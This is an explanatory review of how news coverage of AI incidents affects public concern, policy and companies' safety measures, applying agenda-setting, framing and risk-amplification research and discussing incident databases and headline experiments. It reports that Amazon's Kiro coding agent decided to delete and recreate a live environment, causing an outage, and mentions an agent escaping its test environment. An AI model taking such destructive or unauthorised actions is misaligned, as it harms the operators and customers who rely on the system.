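# How news coverage of AI incidents affects AI companies' safety measures and the public's view of AI risk

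## How news coverage can move the public, policymakers and companies

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Most people hear of such events through the news, and the coverage can lead them to worry about a risk or distrust a company. It can also lead policymakers to open an investigation or write a rule. The company that built the system may respond by changing the product, rewriting a policy or testing more carefully before its next release. Scholars of politics, communication and risk have studied such effects since the early 1970s, mostly in elections, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and their ideas apply to AI with some adjustment.

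On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (*Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, 2025). Meta confirmed that the document containing the rules was genuine. It had already cut the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children, after Reuters sent it questions earlier that month, according to Godoy's *US senators call for Meta probe after Reuters report* (2025). Two Republican senators, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, called for a congressional investigation the day the story appeared. Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive the next day, telling him to preserve all relevant records (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) sent a further letter on 19 August, citing Reuters and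 the Financial Times.

### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the public's tendency to judge an issue more important when the news covers it heavily. The idea took its modern form from McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, which compared what voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, cared about during the 1968 presidential campaign with what their news sources covered.

The researchers drew names at random from the voter rolls of five precincts and interviewed only people who had not definitely decided how to vote, since such voters seemed most open to campaign news. They completed 100 interviews between 18 September and 6 October, asking each person to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over nearly the same period, they collected coverage from the nine outlets that supplied almost all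 the town's political news: five newspapers, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening broadcasts of NBC and CBS. They sorted the answers and news items into 15 categories and separated major items, such as television stories of 45 seconds or more, from minor ones.

Voters' concerns matched the emphasis in the news almost perfectly. The correlation was +.967 for major news items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 is an exact match. McCombs and Shaw also found that in 18 of 24 comparisons, the concerns of voters who leaned towards a candidate were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own side.

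Correlations this close to 1 are easy to overinterpret because the campaign had only five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and short lists line up more easily than long ones. In a later review, McCombs reported a more modest result, with the vast majority of such comparisons yielding correlations of +.50 or better.

A correlation also cannot show whether news coverage shapes public concern. Editors may instead be covering what readers already care about, or an event such as a war or a riot may drive both. McCombs and Shaw conceded that their figures did not prove agenda-setting, but they thought it the most likely explanation. They reasoned that few voters ever met a candidate, so the news was nearly their only source, and that five of the nine outlets were national and had little reason to adjust to Chapel Hill. *Experimental Demonstrations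 of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* listed the direction of causation among the points researchers still disputed, and used experiments to settle it. A follow-up study in Charlotte during the 1972 campaign used panel data, from repeated interviews with the same people, to see whether coverage or concern changed first, according to AURA Lab's *Agenda-Setting Theory*.

AURA Lab also notes that effects are strongest for issues that audiences cannot experience directly. AI seems to be such an issue, because *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) counts it among the novel technologies with which ordinary citizens have little personal experience. That is less true of everyday faults such as a chatbot's wrong answer, which many people have now encountered, but it still holds for more dramatic incidents, since few readers have watched an AI agent delete a working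 system. Researchers have begun to test the effect directly with experiments on AI headlines.

### Framing

Heavy coverage can make people think about AI risk without determining what they think the risk is. That depends on how stories frame it. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A story may do all four or only some.

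Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the experimenters described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it.

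An outage at Amazon shows the same thing with an AI incident. In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, use to track their spending failed for 13 hours in one region. In a report that TechTarget dates to 19 February 2026, the Financial Times said the failure resulted from changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Neither side disputed the outage or the engineers' use of Kiro.

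| | Frame in the Financial Times report | Frame in Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | An AI agent took down a live system for 13 hours | One service failed briefly in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without human intervention | A misconfigured role, which could trip up any tool or person |
| Judgement | Small, but "entirely foreseeable" in the words of a senior employee | An ordinary operational mistake |
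| Remedy it implies | Limit what AI agents may do without human approval | Tighten permissions for everyone |

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reported that Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80 per cent weekly use for its AI coding tool and was tracking adoption closely. This supports yet another frame, in which a reader may blame management pressure and want the target dropped, a remedy that appears in neither column of the table. Entman thought that what a frame omits is as important as what it includes. He also argued that reporters can follow the rules of objectivity and still leave one frame dominant, because scattered opposing facts do not amount to a rival account. Similarly, GeekWire observed that Amazon's "user error" defence was already in the original Financial Times article, and that the company's blog post mostly restated it more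 prominently.

Amazon had more outages in the spring, and internal documents initially listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, citing CNBC, that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon maintained that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that AI did not cause it.

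### How attention rises and fades

In a 1972 essay on environmental policy the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in a domestic problem usually runs through five stages, which Downs called the issue-attention cycle. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces the argument at length:

1. In the pre-problem stage the harm exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be once people pay attention.
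2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, often after some dramatic event, people become frightened and also confident that a solution is near.
3. People then realise the cost. A real solution would take a great deal of money and some sacrifice, and part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions.
4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue arrives.
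5. In the post-problem stage attention stays low, with occasional revivals. Institutions and programmes that people set up during the peak nearly always survive.

If AI incidents follow this path, companies and legislators feel the strongest pressure to act when the public expects a quick solution and has not yet considered the sacrifices involved. That favors changes that are easy to make. A change that would make a chatbot less engaging or delay a release has to keep its support after the drawbacks become clear. Still, a measure with its own staff, budget or legal basis should last longer after coverage fades than a promise kept only while reporters are asking about it. Downs had government bodies in mind, however, and a company can close a safety team more easily than a legislature can close an agency.

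Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These problems tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack lasting excitement. The serious harms of chatbots fit the first two conditions well enough. They fit the third less clearly, because stories about machines out of control have an appeal that stories about traffic congestion lack.

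Research on focusing events gives more weight to what triggers the attention. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to political scientist John Kingdon, who used it in 1984 for a crisis that brings a problem to policymakers' attention. Thomas Birkland later made it precise enough to measure. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, concentrates that harm on a place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. In *After Disaster*, he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

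AI incidents fit this definition loosely. An earthquake is obvious when it happens, but Amazon's outage took place in December and became public in February, and Meta's staff knew the chatbot rules before anyone outside did. In both cases the sudden event was the publication, so journalists and their sources decided whether and when the incident could focus attention.

Birkland was more hopeful than Downs about what remains after public attention fades. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. School shootings attract attention but seldom change policy, because each side promotes its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues caution that single events tend not to create an opportunity for policy change, which more often follows an accumulation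 of similar experience. They add that a new law does not prove that anyone has learned, since many laws only send more money to existing programmes. Both points apply directly to AI. At a panel on AI "shock events" reported in IAPP's *AI risks are here*, one speaker said that new regulation does not always come from the biggest event, and that timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter.

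### The social amplification of risk

A minor incident sometimes causes more alarm than a serious one. To explain this, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that news of a danger passes through scientists, reporters, activists, public agencies, friends and others. Each filters and interprets the information before passing it on, so the danger can come to seem larger or smaller than experts rate it. The sheer volume of coverage raises concern, as do public disputes among experts, dramatic presentation and powerful symbols, such as the mushroom cloud in the case of nuclear energy.

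The part of the theory most relevant to AI is what Kasperson and colleagues called signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little public disturbance, because people understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody fully understands or controls the system. Under this theory, an AI incident that injures nobody can provoke a strong reaction, while frequent, dull harms provoke little. Kasperson and colleagues gave indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as examples of well-documented dangers that interest the public too little.

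Researchers disagree about whether a strong reaction to a small incident is a mistake. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats it as a distortion and recommends that policymakers develop automated tools to flag viral but low-severity cases. Kasperson and colleagues rejected the distinction between "true" and distorted risk, and argued that public reaction can correct expert assessments that count only deaths and damage. Their caution has some force for AI, because some incidents matter mainly as evidence, and the number of people hurt so far is a poor measure of those. For example, an agent that leaves its test environment and harms no one may have revealed a weakness that a more capable agent could exploit.

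Amplification can also distort risk assessment. In 1984, amid intense public concern about the pesticide ethylene dibromide in food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were also a significant source. An AI company would make the same error if its testers looked hardest for whatever problem had recently been in the news. Because the theory of amplification allows for reactions both too large and too small, it explains cases after the fact more easily than it predicts them. Kasperson and colleagues offered it as a first framework for others to test.

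### How coverage reaches a company

Kasperson and colleagues listed the consequences that can follow a public reaction, including lost sales, political pressure, tighter regulation and higher liability and insurance costs. Each of these gives a company a reason to act. For AI companies the main routes are these:

- Customers can leave, and the damage can spread to competitors. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese in the 1980s, worldwide consumption fell by more than a quarter for all producers, including French rivals who had at first welcomed the news. Amazon had a particular reason to worry, since it uses Kiro itself and also sells it.
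- Investors can sell their shares or question the strategy. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 devastated the utility that owned it, although the radiation probably killed no one.
- Staff can object, resign or talk to reporters. Amazon employees were among the Financial Times' sources, so staff can start the coverage as well as respond to it.
- Regulators and legislators can demand documents, hold hearings and write rules. The senators who wrote to Meta in August 2025 were working from news reports.
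- Courts can award damages and force companies to hand over internal records. Coverage may help an injured family to recognise its own case and find a lawyer, and a lawsuit in turn gives reporters new material.
- Managers can learn something about their own product. A reporter's question may be the first that senior staff hear of a problem which engineers or policy writers have known about for months.

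Meta deleted its rules on romantic role-play before the story about them was published. Journalists' questions may have alerted managers who had never read the rules, or managers may have known about them and not wanted to defend them in public. Coverage works by informing a company in the first case and by threatening it in the second, and only a company that learned something has much reason to look for similar faults elsewhere. Outsiders seldom have the evidence to tell which happened, but they can observe whether companies change their policies after bad press, and researchers have measured this for social media platforms.

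### Visible and substantive fixes

A visible fix is a change that outsiders can see at once and that addresses the problem as journalists described it. A substantive fix is a change that someone has shown to make the failure, or others like it, less likely or less harmful. A change can be both or neither. Outsiders may never see some of the most useful changes, such as narrower permissions on an internal system.

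Meta's deletion was visible and addressed exactly what the story had reported. Whether it was substantive depends on how the chatbots behaved afterwards, which the wording of a policy document cannot show. Amazon's most concrete change after the Kiro outage was mandatory peer review, which requires a second person to check before anyone gets access to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools previously had the same permissions as an operator, with no such check. The measure makes sense under both accounts of the incident, and it should lower the risk if reviewers actually do the checks, but one Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

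A visible fix can raise the risk. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, even though shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of a plant's operation. But a fix that lacks evidence is not necessarily cosmetic, since it may work well and not have been tested yet.

Five questions help to tell these possibilities apart, whatever the incident:

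1. How did journalists tell the story, and which cause and remedy did they put first?
2. What did the company change within days?
3. What did it change later?
4. Who checked the change: the company itself, an outside tester, a regulator, or a reporter who tried the product again?
5. Did the change last once coverage faded?

### Why the effect of coverage is hard to isolate

News coverage is rarely the only pressure on a company. Hawley's letter reached Meta one day after the Reuters story, and the next letter from senators came four days after that. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recounts that after an incident at OpenAI in 2026, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in the company's chief executive for a briefing, and on the same day fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data. Any safety measure that a company announces in the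 weeks after an incident could be a response to the coverage, the officials, the prospect of lawsuits or the incident itself. The officials may also have acted because of the news stories, in which case the coverage had an indirect effect.

The order of events sometimes helps show why a company acted. Meta's deletion came before publication, so the senators cannot have caused it, and the reporters' questions almost certainly did. Amazon described its safeguards as already in place when it replied to the Financial Times, one day after the article and about two months after the outage. It had probably adopted most of them because of the outage, and the article mainly made them public.

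A safety measure is also more likely to have come from news coverage if it matches a detail in a news story and no regulator or plaintiff had requested it. Comparing the company with a similar one that received no coverage, or the failure with a similar one that went unreported, would provide stronger evidence. Such comparisons are scarce for AI because unreported failures leave few public traces. When news stories, official letters and lawsuits all came before a change, the timing supports at most the conclusion that coverage was one of several pressures on the company.

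## Which AI harms reach the news, and which companies answer

Unreported AI failures are also missing from the records that researchers use to study AI harm, because those records come mostly from news stories. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, which depends on volunteers who send in articles, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to scan the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the Monitor. Both collections are good sources on what journalists cover but poor measures of how often AI harms people, and the error is much larger for some harms than for others.

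### How a news story becomes an incident record

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, where editors check it and group it with others about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions to the database, which then held 1,460 incidents. Just 123 named contributors made 4,932 of those submissions, so what a small group reads has a large effect on which incidents the database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) surveys the 109 entries added between February and April 2026, including Amazon's Kiro outage of December 2025.

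According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a news-tracking company that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into a single event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident if it caused harm, a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm, or neither. If the articles about one event point to different labels, the event gets the most common one. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, so a later article is likely to appear as a separate event.

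Duplicate entries and general articles can greatly inflate the monitor's count of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

Most AI harms never reach an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe the steps involved. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and record it. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, and the database's maintainers have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition. Some harms drop out at each step, and the losses compound. Sudden, dramatic events with an articulate English-speaking victim usually reach the database. If a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country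 marks down everyone in certain postcodes, nobody may ever connect the individual refusals.

The team also made an estimate for chatbots and self-harm that did not depend on news. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how often its models responded well. The team applied these figures to all American chatbot users and estimated that about 2.4 million conversations had a harmful or inadequate reply in 2024, and 4 million in 2025. These totals are not directly comparable with the three cases, because an inadequate reply is far from a death. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. But it includes the share of conversations that went badly, which a count of news stories cannot show. That share fell from about 60 per cent to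 about a third, because conversations about suicide or self-harm roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, while the number that went badly rose more slowly. The team's model gave a weight of 59 per cent to this reading, 10 per cent to a worsening risk and the rest to no clear trend.

Self-driving cars allow a direct check of news-based incident records, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with the news-based AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025 and found a correlation of only 0.123. The correlation was still not significant after allowing for delays of up to six months. Some of the gap is expected, since companies must report minor collisions that newspapers wouldn't cover. But the mandatory reports also changed markedly in early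 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, and the database did not reflect those changes.

Few other AI harms must be recorded, and the new laws in the European Union and California will not soon create a public record. They require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but as of May 2026 neither required the authorities to publish the reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

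### Which harms are gaining coverage

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes' shares of the coverage grow, some rise and fall intermittently, and others decline. A theme's share can decline even when the number of stories about it goes up.

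At a conference in January 2026, the monitor's developers reported that the number of reported incidents was increasing but had remained stable as a proportion of all AI-related news events (OECD, 2026). Much of the apparent surge in AI harm therefore reflects a surge in AI news. AI may still have become more dangerous, because the comparison is with news events, many of them product launches, rather than with how much people use AI. Harm could increase without raising the proportion if announcements increased at least as fast.

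The AI Incident Database gives more detail on individual harms. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the number of incidents in it grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots, including delusions, rose. Reports of malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. The eightfold figure probably exaggerates the trend. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 because of a limitation in data collection, not because there were fewer incidents.

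The database draws on news coverage and can also influence it. Early in 2026, a post on its blog described fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio of real people) as "now a default business model". Four days later, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a Guardian headline said a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale. Someone who read both would have seen the claim in two sources, though both relied on one editor's interpretation of earlier news.

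### How countries and political outlets differ

The risks that readers hear about also depend on where they live and what they read. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to summarise every negative effect that an article reported and to assign each one to one of seven risk categories. The final sample contained 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles. These are the percentages of each country's articles that covered four of the categories:

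| | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

American and South African outlets wrote most often about jobs, inequality and similar harms, while outlets in the other four countries wrote most often about malicious use. Human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance on AI and loss of personal autonomy, was the least covered category in every country. It was mentioned in 9.3 per cent of articles. Much of the coverage of chatbots and suicide came after the sample ended.

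In the United States, right-leaning outlets covered malicious use in 43.1 per cent of their articles and discrimination in 36.1 per cent, compared with 36.2 and 24.9 per cent for left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets gave more coverage to social and economic harm, which appeared in 36.7 per cent of their articles and 25.7 per cent of those from right-leaning outlets. The two groups could also report different kinds of stories within the same category. A left-leaning outlet's story about discrimination might concern mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, while a right-leaning outlet's might concern a chatbot whose answers favored leftists. In coverage of AI system failures, right-leaning outlets tended to stress extinction or loss of control, while left-leaning outlets tended to stress unreliable products.

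These figures have substantial limits. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, and the right-leaning group contains about 460 articles. They also left out coverage in other languages, which matters a great deal in India and South Africa. But if the differences hold, a company under pressure from coverage faces more than one demand, and a fix that satisfies critics on the left may be what critics on the right object to.

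### How much of the coverage comes from the industry

Most stories about AI do not concern incidents. Nielsen, then director of Oxford University's Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, summarises the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A 2018 study of British media found that nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources in them came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found few critical voices, and a review of 30 published studies found that coverage was mostly positive and framed AI in economic terms.

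Most of this work predates the boom in generative AI that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and coverage has probably become more critical since. About 40 per cent of the 31,252 articles that Allaham and colleagues retrieved reported at least one negative effect. Nine of their 40 search terms came from articles in the AI Incident Database, which may have raised that share somewhat. Nielsen also cites early work that found that British headlines about generative AI swung between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

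Companies can also break bad news about themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revealed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack in which the attackers used its coding assistant. A company that does this gives the first account of what went wrong and how it responded. Nielsen found that reporters often take claims about the technology at face value, so they may also accept announced fixes with little scrutiny.

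### Which companies answer

The most detailed study of what happens after an AI incident is *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). It uses the AI Incident Database as of 10 March 2025, when the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Since the start of 2023, the database's editors had been marking reports that contained a response, meaning an official public reply from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the AI system. They hoped developers would explain what went wrong, as airlines and investigators do after an accident, so that others could avoid the same failures.

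Richards and colleagues read 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, that were marked as describing a company's response, and found that 97 per cent did not fit the definition. Many recorded the reactions of other people, such as victims, parents or legislators. Others quoted a company spokesperson whom a journalist or regulator had approached, and these replies often blamed somebody else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented AI authors, said that an outside supplier had provided them. The developer of a tool for predicting sepsis, which made far more errors in a hospital than its advertising suggested, pointed out that customers could adjust it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to AI incidents and has a separate category for denial and defensive action.

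Only five reports were official replies that companies had volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter within a day of its launch in 2016. Another came from the operator of a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, and another from Google, about historical images made by its Gemini chatbot. The companies could hardly have denied these incidents, and all of them promised to learn and improve. According to Richards and colleagues, none explained what it was learning or what it would do differently. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the replies whether a fix was substantive or only visible.

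Incidents were less likely to have a marked response when a single known organisation had built and deployed the system. About one in 27 of these incidents had one, compared with about one in seven of those with no known developer or deployer. Incidents with a single known organisation made up almost 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of those with a response. Those with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 per cent of the database and 29 per cent of those with a response.

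Four-fifths of the incidents with no known maker involved deepfakes, and most responses to them were public calls for action. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of its female students had been circulating. Parents wrote to one another, organised meetings and demanded that the school teach students about the misuse of AI. The police investigated but never recovered any images. A 14-year-old student who said she was among the victims founded a charity and lobbied in Washington with her mother. New Jersey promised new legislation, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill to criminalise sharing such images. Richards and colleagues suggest that people mobilised because the victims had no legal recourse. They also point out that the debate focused on the perpetrators and largely ignored the social media companies whose services let people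 share the images anonymously.

The percentages make the comparison look firmer than it is. The editors set out to collect company replies but recorded public reactions where there was no company, so the two groups contain different things. The 29 per cent represents only about 14 incidents, and the Westfield case alone supplied 21 responses. The safest conclusion is that coverage can produce strong demands for new laws when there is no company to blame, and that a known company can often get by with saying very little.

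Companies' responses also seemed to depend on who was harmed. After Tay, Microsoft published a blog post, but when one of its AI failures harmed another organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. In seven cases, a company's system harmed its own users and there was some response. Officials used existing trade or data-protection law in three of them. In the other four, the companies mostly acknowledged the problem or switched off a feature for a while. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

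They also acknowledge the limits of the data. News outlets favor surprising and controversial events, and volunteers submit only a small fraction of the coverage, almost all of it in English. The number of reports on an incident does not measure how much attention it received, because one keen contributor may have added most of them. The reports seldom contain enough technical detail to show what went wrong. A company with no recorded response may still have fixed the system without telling anyone, or replied somewhere no volunteer looked.

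### Harms with little coverage and little response

Famous cases are a biased sample of how companies behave, because they are the ones in which reporters kept asking questions. Police use of AI shows what can happen without that pressure. Richards and colleagues found a large group of incidents in which a government agency had used a known company's system and harmed members of the public. A third of these involved the police. Only one incident in the whole group led to a marked response, when the Detroit police tightened their rules on face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. In another, a Chicago man spent nearly a year in jail on a murder charge that relied on ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. In a newer case from Atherton's roundup, a Tennessee woman reportedly spent months in jail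 over a fraud in North Dakota after a face-recognition error.

Slow harms are even less likely to attract notice. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains that incident databases define an incident as a single event, which excludes damage that builds up over months, such as a decline in critical thinking. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, probably undercounts emotional dependence on chatbots for the same reason, since it rarely produces an event that anyone could report. None of the study's records contain a child's own account, because every one came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. Reporters may not contact a company whose product causes this kind of harm until there is a death or a lawsuit to cover.

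Incident databases can also miss harms outside the English-speaking world. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries accounted for 60 per cent of the incidents in another database, the AIAAIC repository. When Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe in early 2026, he found a series of medical scams that the AI Incident Database had missed, some more than a year old. In Kosovo, a video that appeared to be AI-generated used the likeness of a cardiologist to sell a product for high blood pressure. In Albania, another used an emergency doctor to advertise a "miracle" cream. Victims may lose money and make worse decisions about their treatment. Reporters usually have no AI company to question about such scams, because they rarely learn which tool the scammers used. According to Booth, more than a third of the incidents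 in the AI Incident Database since 2023 have had no known developer.

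## How headlines change what people and legislators worry about

Incident databases record which harms reporters covered, but not how the stories affected readers. To measure this, researchers randomly assign people different headlines or articles and then compare their survey answers. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), one of the largest such experiments on AI, tested the common complaint that alarming coverage draws attention away from present harms.

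### The distraction argument

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates extreme risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later the Washington Post called the danger "purely hypothetical".

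*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, makes technology executives prominent in the debate, and leads companies to steer discussion towards the future. The argument needs evidence that each of these effects occurs, that talk of extinction causes it, and that present harms get less attention as a result. The paper accepts that executives who oppose regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from current harms, but it doubts that companies talk mainly about the future, because their recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands.

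Another version of the argument is about ordinary readers. If people can worry about only so much, then becoming more afraid of extinction should make them worry less about discrimination or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis.

### What headlines about catastrophe did

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each group saw five headlines with short opening texts, all about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups.

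Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. After the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in May and used all three questions in June.

The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed people's ratings. The numbers in brackets are P values, adjusted for the large number of tests. A low P value means chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

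| What people rated | February (3,000, US) | May (3,000, US and UK) | June (4,800, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, scale of 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
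| Impact of present harms, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines twice raised the rating for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had distracted people from present harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Only one did, in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not replicate it. The June figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. In February the headlines about catastrophe raised the rating for present harms, perhaps because reading about one danger makes AI seem more dangerous in general.

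People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. That is true of how likely they thought the risks were, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, which is surprising if they took the catastrophic scenarios literally.

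### What one sitting cannot show

Reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor substitute for following months of news. The experiments do not show whether the effect lasted a week, or whether fifty stories would have a larger effect than five. By 2024 participants had also lived through more than a year of heavy coverage of ChatGPT, so even the control group had read plenty about AI. If that coverage had already changed people's priorities, it would have changed them equally in all four groups, so comparing the groups could not reveal it. Researchers could detect such a change by interviewing the same people repeatedly, as was done in Charlotte in 1972.

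Distraction could also happen before a story reaches readers, because editors have limited space and legislatures have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

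Surveys can capture what people have absorbed over a long period, but it is hard to identify causes from them. Yao and Xi (2026), in *Where Risk Travels*, surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Users who perceived more hallucination tended to think that the media hyped AI, and those who perceived more hype tended to see more risk and to be more willing to share information. None of these was associated with more checking of the AI's output.

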